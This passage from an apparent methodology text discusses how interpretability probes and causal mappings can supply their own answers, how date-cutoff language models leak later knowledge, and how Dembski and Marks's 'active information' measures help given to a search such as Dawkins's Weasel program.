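The tools researchers use to look inside a network can also supply the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy might mean that the network represents parts of speech, or that the probe learned the task on its own.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label, so that "table" might always be a verb, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network had no reason to learn these labels, so any success should come from the probe. They defined

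selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 95% is poor evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as more flexible ones and were more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property, while low selectivity is inconclusive.

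*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which is a different skill from working out a word's role in a sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the control gave a misleading result for a method that queries the language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. A network's record of which word it is reading helps with random labels, but the control assumes that nothing in the network can.

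More recent controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how much a probe can achieve from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, so they were using more than position. The average margins were 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

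#### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Researchers also make stronger claims, such as that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test such a claim, they often look for a mapping between the network's internal values and the algorithm's variables. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. This looks much safer than a probe because they intervene in the network instead of just reading from it.

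But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between a network's internal values and an algorithm's variables can be as complicated as the researcher likes, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for the same task. Their main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that changing a layer's values can produce any output, and that the network solves the task. The first assumption helps explain why. If the internal values still identify the input, a flexible enough mapping can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never computes those variables itself.

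Their experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and must answer "Juana". The algorithm they tested chooses the answer from the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, even language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. With a linear mapping, which can only form weighted sums of the internal values, the match was close to perfect only after the model had finished training.

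Allowing only linear mappings avoids the trivial matches but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store variables nonlinearly, though it notes that nobody had yet found a clear example of this in a large language model. So failing to find a linear match doesn't rule out the algorithm.

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments, one of the algorithms never matched much better than chance, apparently because the mapping wasn't powerful enough. A researcher can therefore still tell good matches from bad ones by testing the mapping on new kinds of input and by applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights. If the random copy matches just as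 well, the match is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### New cases and models with a cutoff date

A steered formula may fit the cases its designer had in mind and fail elsewhere, so it can be tested on new cases. The critics of the wormhole experiment found their best evidence by examining the fermions that nobody had trained on. The competing answers must clearly differ on the new cases. At x = 2, exponents of 1.47 and 1.2 give values of y only about 20% apart, but at x = 100 they give 871 and 251. Extra data from the original range might not separate them, and, as with split-half checks in cryo-EM, agreement between two sets is weak evidence if the same steering affected both. A failure far outside the original range can also mislead, because the real relationship may change there.

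For language models, a new case is usually a question written after the training data were collected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the Qwen model's release. This is consistent with the model having seen the older questions, but doesn't prove it, because the studies differ in their prompts, settings and models. New questions may also be harder than old ones, or so similar to them that memory still helps.

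A more thorough approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. If the cutoff held and the model works out something discovered later, it can't have copied the answer. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including one with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which its developers built to keep knowledge of the future out of tests of financial forecasting. Instructing a modern model to write as if it were 1900 isn't enough. Extra training on old books isn't enough either, because, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) points out, the model still has no real cutoff.

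Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. To test the cutoff, they first measured the probability that the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. The probability fell for events around and after the cutoff, while that from a modern Llama model stayed roughly level. The modern model is an important control because descriptions of recent events might have been harder to predict for another reason, such as unfamiliar names.

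They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The results below use the looser of two scoring rules, which doesn't require the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff it knew | Events after the cutoff it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on about 288,000 instructions | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

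TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score in the last column is nearly worthless as evidence of a clean cutoff, because the model also recalled almost nothing about its own period. TypewriterLM's 0.6% is a small leak, about 7 of 1,168 later events. But the model also failed to recall most of the earlier events, which were certainly available to it, so it may contain later knowledge that the questions didn't reveal.

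#### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks. Text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM's training data because library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore be dated before 1913 if the journal began before then. Libraries also add modern stamps, notes and catalogue entries to old books. The developers removed many of these additions, but another historical model still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 correctly named who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff.

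Training a model to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge, because the examples are usually written by modern people or models. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues built the answers from old documents, using only words in the source passage and a short list of common function words. But Claude, a modern model, wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then reviewed. Language models also helped choose which examples to keep, so modern preferences could still have influenced the selection. Their test also can't detect later attitudes and values, because these don't correspond to any particular event.

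A system can have a strict date cutoff in its main data and still leak later knowledge through a smaller component. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) measures how unusual a mathematical proof was when it was added to a library by comparing it only with earlier entries. It finds similar theorems with a language encoder, and Somani trained a separate copy for each period on earlier proofs only. But every copy started from the same general-purpose encoder, which may have learned later mathematics in its original training. Filtering the library by date can't remove that knowledge. Somani replaced the similar theorems with unrelated ones to see whether the scores changed, but acknowledges that this test can't prove the encoder has no such knowledge.

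Even with a perfect training cutoff, the person asking the questions can supply later knowledge. Someone who knows what physicists discovered in 1915 can ask a model trained only on text up to 1913 the right questions in the right order, and stop when it gives the right answer.

### Measuring how much help a search had

Probability can be used to measure how much help a search receives. The usual example is the Weasel program, which Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how selection differs from pure chance. The program starts with 28 random characters, each a capital letter or a space. It makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and repeats. In Dawkins's first run, it reached the phrase in 43 generations.

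Each of the phrase's 28 places can hold any of 27 symbols, so a blind guess is right one time in 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Finding the phrase therefore takes log₂(27²⁸), or about 133 bits of information. The programmer supplied this information by typing in the phrase and writing the program to compare every copy with it.

William Dembski and Robert Marks generalised the calculation in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Let p be the probability that blind guessing finds the target, and q the probability that the assisted search does. They define the search's active information as

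log₂(q/p)

Each bit means the assistance doubled the chance of success. The Weasel program succeeds almost every time, so q is about 1 and its active information is about 133 bits relative to one blind guess. A fairer comparison gives both searches the same number of guesses. If the program made 100 copies in each of 43 generations, it tried 4,300 strings. Blind guessing is about 2¹² times as likely to succeed with 4,300 tries as with one, which reduces the active information to about 121 bits.

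The ratio also measures less obvious kinds of help. With ten columns of planetary data, BACON would have had 315 possible laws of the simple kind, but its designers gave it the right two columns, which left seven. For a program that picks a law at random, this help amounts to log₂(315/7), or 5.5 bits. In the earlier example, steering raised the chance of matching a false hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.9, which amounts to log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. A tester can estimate such figures by running the procedure on null data with and without the suspected help.

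The result depends heavily on what counts as blind guessing. Someone who knew the phrase came from *Hamlet* could pick at random from the play's roughly 4,000 lines and would need only about 12 bits. The ratio also doesn't show where the help came from, because real data raise the chance of success too. A high figure for an ordinary learning system could mean that it learned a lot or that someone gave it the answer. To measure supplied knowledge, the tester has to keep the data the same and change only what the designer contributed.

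Dembski and Marks draw much larger conclusions, which don't follow from the definition. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He and Marks argue that finding a good search by chance is at least as hard as finding the target by chance, so the information in a successful search must have a source. They suggest that biological evolution would need such a source too.

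Critics have disputed both the account of Weasel and the argument about evolution. Dembski and Marks analysed a version of the program that locks each letter in place once it is correct, but Dawkins's description contains no such rule. Dawkins had also warned that the program is a misleading model of evolution, because evolution has no distant target. Biologist Joe Felsenstein and computer scientist Tom English objected in 2015 that the argument averages over every conceivable search, most of which look nothing like reproducing organisms. They argued that evolution does better than blind guessing once some organisms leave more offspring than others. They added that ordinary physics tends to make similar organisms similarly successful, so small improvements can accumulate without anyone planning them.

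These replies seem right, and the ratio is still just as useful for judging a computer program. Dembski and Marks can still ask why the laws of physics allow evolution to work, but calculating log₂(q/p) doesn't show whether anyone chose those laws.
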